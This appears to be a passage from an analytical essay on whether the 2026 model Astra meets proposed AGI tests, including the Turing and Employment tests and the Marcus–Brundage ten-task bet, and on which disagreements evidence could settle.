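The AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. According to Johnson, judges in a 2025 study at UC San Diego took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people, so an OpenAI model had passed before Astra existed. But such a result mostly reflects what judges expect a human to sound like, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, was also said to have passed.

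The AGI Society again cites earlier GPT models for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Developers can't explain most of what a large language model produces, including its mistakes, so a model might pass without being especially creative.

Astra scored much lower on some other benchmarks in the comparison than on ARC-AGI-3, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Neither figure comes with a human score, so neither clearly shows that Astra does worse than people.

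The AGI Society acknowledges that some of the proposed abilities have not been tested on Astra. Several tests on its list require a body. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, for example, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which a language model can't attempt without a robot. The list also includes driving, where Waymo has compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, but a good result there would be evidence about Waymo's system, not Astra.

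The test most relevant to paid work is Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nobody has come close to running it in full. OpenAI didn't even report a GDPval score for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), although it defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

*The AGI Society* also includes a test that is the subject of a bet. In December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks, none of them physical. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, someone betting for money would need to be about 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side.

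| Intended level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without false claims; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn any published proof into a form a computer can check |

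The comparison group changes from row to row, and every task counts equally. Some tasks are also harder than their row suggests. The obituaries, for example, have to be as good as those in the *New York Times*, and few ordinary adults could write one that good.

*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote when Astra came out in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

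That count was probably too low by the bet's own rules. A panel of judges will decide, and a task can count even if no one has done it, as long as it could be done with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Two tasks look much closer to being achieved than a count of zero implies. One is learning new video games, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though those games are far simpler than most commercial ones. The other is turning proofs into a form a computer can check, which Anthropic's agents have done for Fermat's Last Theorem. One proof isn't enough to pass the suggested test, which is 20 papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures, but it would be surprising if AI systems still couldn't do this at the end of 2027.

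The threshold of eight is very high for a test of general intelligence. Only six tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system must also complete at least two from the last row to pass. If one is the proof task, the other has to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery that could win one of the world's top prizes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticises Marcus for this, arguing that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence. The criticism is reasonable. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so an AI that fails the test could still be better than most people at most tasks.

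Forrester also reports that Marcus accused Jensen Huang of declaring AGI with "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus was right about this, and his own test has the advantage that he wrote it down before the results were known.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Nobody in these debates denies that AI beats people at some tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that some systems have matched or exceeded human baselines on particular types of task, and Marcus called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing".

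Many of the remaining disagreements are only about the task mix or the comparison group, so another benchmark score wouldn't resolve them. Chen and colleagues count fields and compare AI with one person at a time, so they could accept every score from Epoch AI's test of its own office work without changing their minds. Epoch AI's managers could accept everything in the *Nature* comment and still not give AI the work, because they compare it with their own staff on their own tasks. Story and Chen disagree about whether moving one's hands is a cognitive task, and Forrester and Marcus disagree about how exceptional the people in the comparison should be.

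Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle them.

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do high scores carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | New, unpublished tasks given to models and people under the same conditions |
| Is AI falling further behind on open-ended work than on checkable work? | The same open-ended projects given to each new generation of models |
| How long do gaps last once researchers find them? | A list of gaps made in advance, including ones that no benchmark covers |
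| How much do AI's best results owe to the people guiding it? | The same problems attempted with less guidance or a less expert guide |

The argument over the Riemann hypothesis centres on the last question. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) says that Alpöge, an expert in mathematics and AI, guided the work for months and that Claude couldn't have done it alone. He concludes that AGI hasn't arrived, since a system with general intelligence wouldn't have needed a mathematician.

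The factual part of this argument may well be right, but its conclusion sets too high a standard. Most mathematicians couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis with or without a collaborator, and nobody doubts their general intelligence. Alpöge's part in the proof matters more for deciding what Claude can do by itself. Most of the credit belongs to the model if a less gifted guide could have got the same result. But if only a handful of people could have steered it, the proof shows what a person and an AI can do together, and much of it shouldn't count in a comparison between AI and people.
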